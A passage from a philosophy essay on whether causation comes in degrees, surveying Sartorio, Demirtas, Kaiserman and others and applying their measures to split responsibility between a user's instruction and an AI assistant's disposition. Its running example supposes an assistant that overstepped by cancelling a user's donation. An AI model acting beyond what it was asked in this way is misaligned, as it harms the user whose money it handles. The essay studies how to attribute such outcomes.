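Even if we can't divide the cancellation, one factor might still be more of a cause than the other. In *More of a Cause?* (2019), the philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that this is an illusion. She is mainly interested in the ethics of war, where some philosophers hold that civilians aren't liable to attack because they contribute less than soldiers to an unjust war.

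*Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) presents Sartorio's argument using two measures of a cause's contribution, which are how close the cause comes to being necessary for the effect and how close it comes to being sufficient. Suppose you are one of many people who shoot a victim at the same moment, and any one bullet would have killed. Your bullet is sufficient but not necessary. Now suppose you are the only shooter, but a bird slows your bullet and also dislodges a boulder, and it takes both the bullet and the boulder to kill the victim. Your bullet is now necessary but not sufficient. You contributed more in the first case if we measure by sufficiency and more in the second if we measure by necessity, and Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between the two measures.

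In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio describes a cook who makes a bean dish with black beans, though any beans would have done, and with cilantro, which no other herb could replace. The beans are the larger ingredient and come closer to being sufficient for the dish, but the cilantro is necessary. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributed more overall.

The two measures can't conflict in this way over the donation, at least if we express both as changes in probability. Removing the instruction lowers the probability by 0.74 and removing the disposition lowers it by 0.70, so the instruction is slightly closer to being necessary. It is also closer to being sufficient, because it adds 0.08 alone and the disposition adds only 0.04. Both gaps are 0.04, and with only two factors they are always equal, because both are *v*(*I*) − *v*(*D*).

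The two measures still disagree about how much more the instruction contributed. Its contribution is about 6% larger by the first measure and twice as large by the second. They also disagree about whether the user contributed more in the original donation case or in the variant where an order and a habit were each enough, because the user's message was necessary in the original and sufficient in the variant. Sartorio's argument is therefore stronger here against stating an amount than against ranking the two factors.

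Demirtas defends degrees of causation against Sartorio by replying that rival theories often give conflicting answers without anyone concluding that their subject is an illusion. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, for example, but few of them infer that no action is right. This reply is fair, but it doesn't help someone who has to state a share, because they would still need to know which measure to use.

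He also argues that causes can differ in degree even when all of them were necessary. Suppose we need ten gallons of water in a tank. Suzy has seven gallons, Timmy has three and nobody else has any. Both must pour in their water, but it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

This seems right, but only because Suzy's seven gallons and Timmy's three are separate parts of the ten, like the bricks in Lewontin's wall. Both contributions were needed for the tank to reach the ten-gallon mark. We can divide the water 70–30, but it is a further step to divide their contributions to reaching the mark in the same way. The donation has nothing that can be divided as the water can. Another of Demirtas's examples is a driver who has an accident in a heavy rainstorm while wearing slightly outdated glasses. The storm raised the risk far more than the glasses did, so he thinks it plausible to call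 the storm more of a cause. That ranks the two causes, but again doesn't give each a share.

Kaiserman, who wrote the thesis *Cause and Context* (2016), takes a position between these two. According to Demirtas, Kaiserman denies that causing is a matter of degree but accepts that contributing is. The instruction and the disposition would then be joint causes of the cancellation, and only their contributions to the joint cause could be larger or smaller. Demirtas thinks this is basically the sense of "degrees of causation" he defends, so their disagreement may be mostly about words.

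Treating the factors as a joint cause avoids the confusing claim that the instruction half-caused the cancellation, but we still have to measure each factor's contribution. We could take how far the probability falls without each factor and rescale the results to add up to 1. The instruction then gets 0.74/1.44, or 51%, and the disposition gets 49%. In the regular version, each gets half. The rescaling is our own choice, and the shares again depend on how many necessary factors we list.

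More recent work is just as divided. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, side with Sartorio. They argue that "degree of causation" doesn't refer to any single thing, and that other things that clearly come in degrees can serve every purpose people want degrees of causation for. In the assistant's case, these might include changes in probability or the amount of money saved. Goh (2023), in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, replies directly to Sartorio and defends the view that contributions can differ along dimensions with no common scale.

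Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, argue that degrees of causality can be useful without a unique measure. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links, so scientists need a way to pick out the important ones. Nutrition researchers use several scores for a healthy diet and still agree that a poor diet causes disease. Illari and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were completely confident that something was a weak cause, which suggests that low ratings don't just express doubt about whether it was a cause.

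This is a good reason to keep graded language when we choose what to investigate or change. A developer with a hundred possible explanations for why the assistant overstepped could use any reasonable measure to decide where to start. Diet researchers can likewise tolerate several scores, because nobody has to pay based on one of them. But dividing a bill takes more than a useful ranking, because the user would owe different amounts under different measures.

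### From causal shares to moral ones

Another objection to degrees of causation concerns their moral consequences. In Demirtas's version, ten teenagers push a boulder off a trapped climber. One is slightly stronger than the rest, but all of them push as hard as they can, and all ten are needed to move the boulder. If the strongest teenager contributed more to the rescue, it might seem to follow that they deserve more praise, which many people would reject.

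Demirtas replies that this follows only if moral responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, a principle he calls Proportionality. Someone can accept degrees of causation and reject Proportionality. He also notes that the objection assumes a particular measure of contribution, roughly how much force each person supplied. By the but-for test, all ten contributed equally. If Proportionality turned out to give implausible results with every plausible measure, he says, we could give it up and keep degrees of causation.

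Demirtas takes the principle's name from the philosopher Sara Bernstein, who has written about how causal proportions relate to moral responsibility. The difficulty appears when we compare two cases in which a pair of assassins fire at the same moment. In the first, either bullet would have killed the victim, and in the second it took both. The assassins aim, intend and fire in the same way each time. If blame is proportionate to causal contribution, we need to know in which case each of them contributed more. It is the second if we measure contribution by necessity and the first if we measure it by sufficiency, although many people would blame the assassins equally in both.

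Demirtas lists Bernstein among those who accept Proportionality, while Illari and colleagues cite her for reasons to doubt that a theory of causation can supply the differences that matter to moral responsibility. These views are compatible, because one can think that responsibility should follow causal contribution and still doubt that any current theory measures the right kind.

Illari and colleagues defend degrees of causation, but they agree with Sartorio that these can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. Even if someone established that the instruction contributed 53% of the cancellation, it would take a separate moral argument to show that the user deserved 53% of the blame. The user might be less to blame, for instance, if they couldn't have foreseen the result, as the discussion of degree of blame showed.

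### One cancellation or a thousand

Some of these arguments no longer hold when we look at many households instead of one. Sober's test rules out using differences between households to divide a single cancellation, but we can still use them to describe a population. For example, switching from reports to hard cuts raises cancellations by 41 percentage points across an even mix of the two models, and that is a fact about those households. Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, similarly interprets heritability causally, as a measure of the range of a cause's influence.

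Sartorio's puzzle also concerns particular events. Illari and colleagues say that degrees of causation are less controversial for general causes, and that Baron and colleagues raise no concerns about degrees of that kind. We can sensibly say that blunt requests lead to more cancellations than polite ones, even if we can't say how much one blunt request contributed to one cancellation.

Lewontin's point about the choice of population applies no matter how many households we have. A different mix of the two models would give a figure other than 41 percentage points. A developer can report any of these figures accurately if it says which households the figure covers, but none of them describes requests and dispositions in general.

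Having more cases doesn't solve the problem of interaction either. Among 1,000 households with both factors, the interaction accounts for 660 cancellations, and we have no better reason than before to assign those 660 to one side or to split them equally. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to divide the effect of a package of policies. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, says that methods for doing this naturally contradict one another because there is no single agreed quantity for them to estimate.

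The argument from interaction therefore counts against dividing any total that includes a joint part, whether the total comes from one run or a million. It doesn't count against dividing totals made only of separate parts. For example, if the model cancels a $20 donation in every household whatever the user asks for, the developer can't blame the users' messages for that $20.
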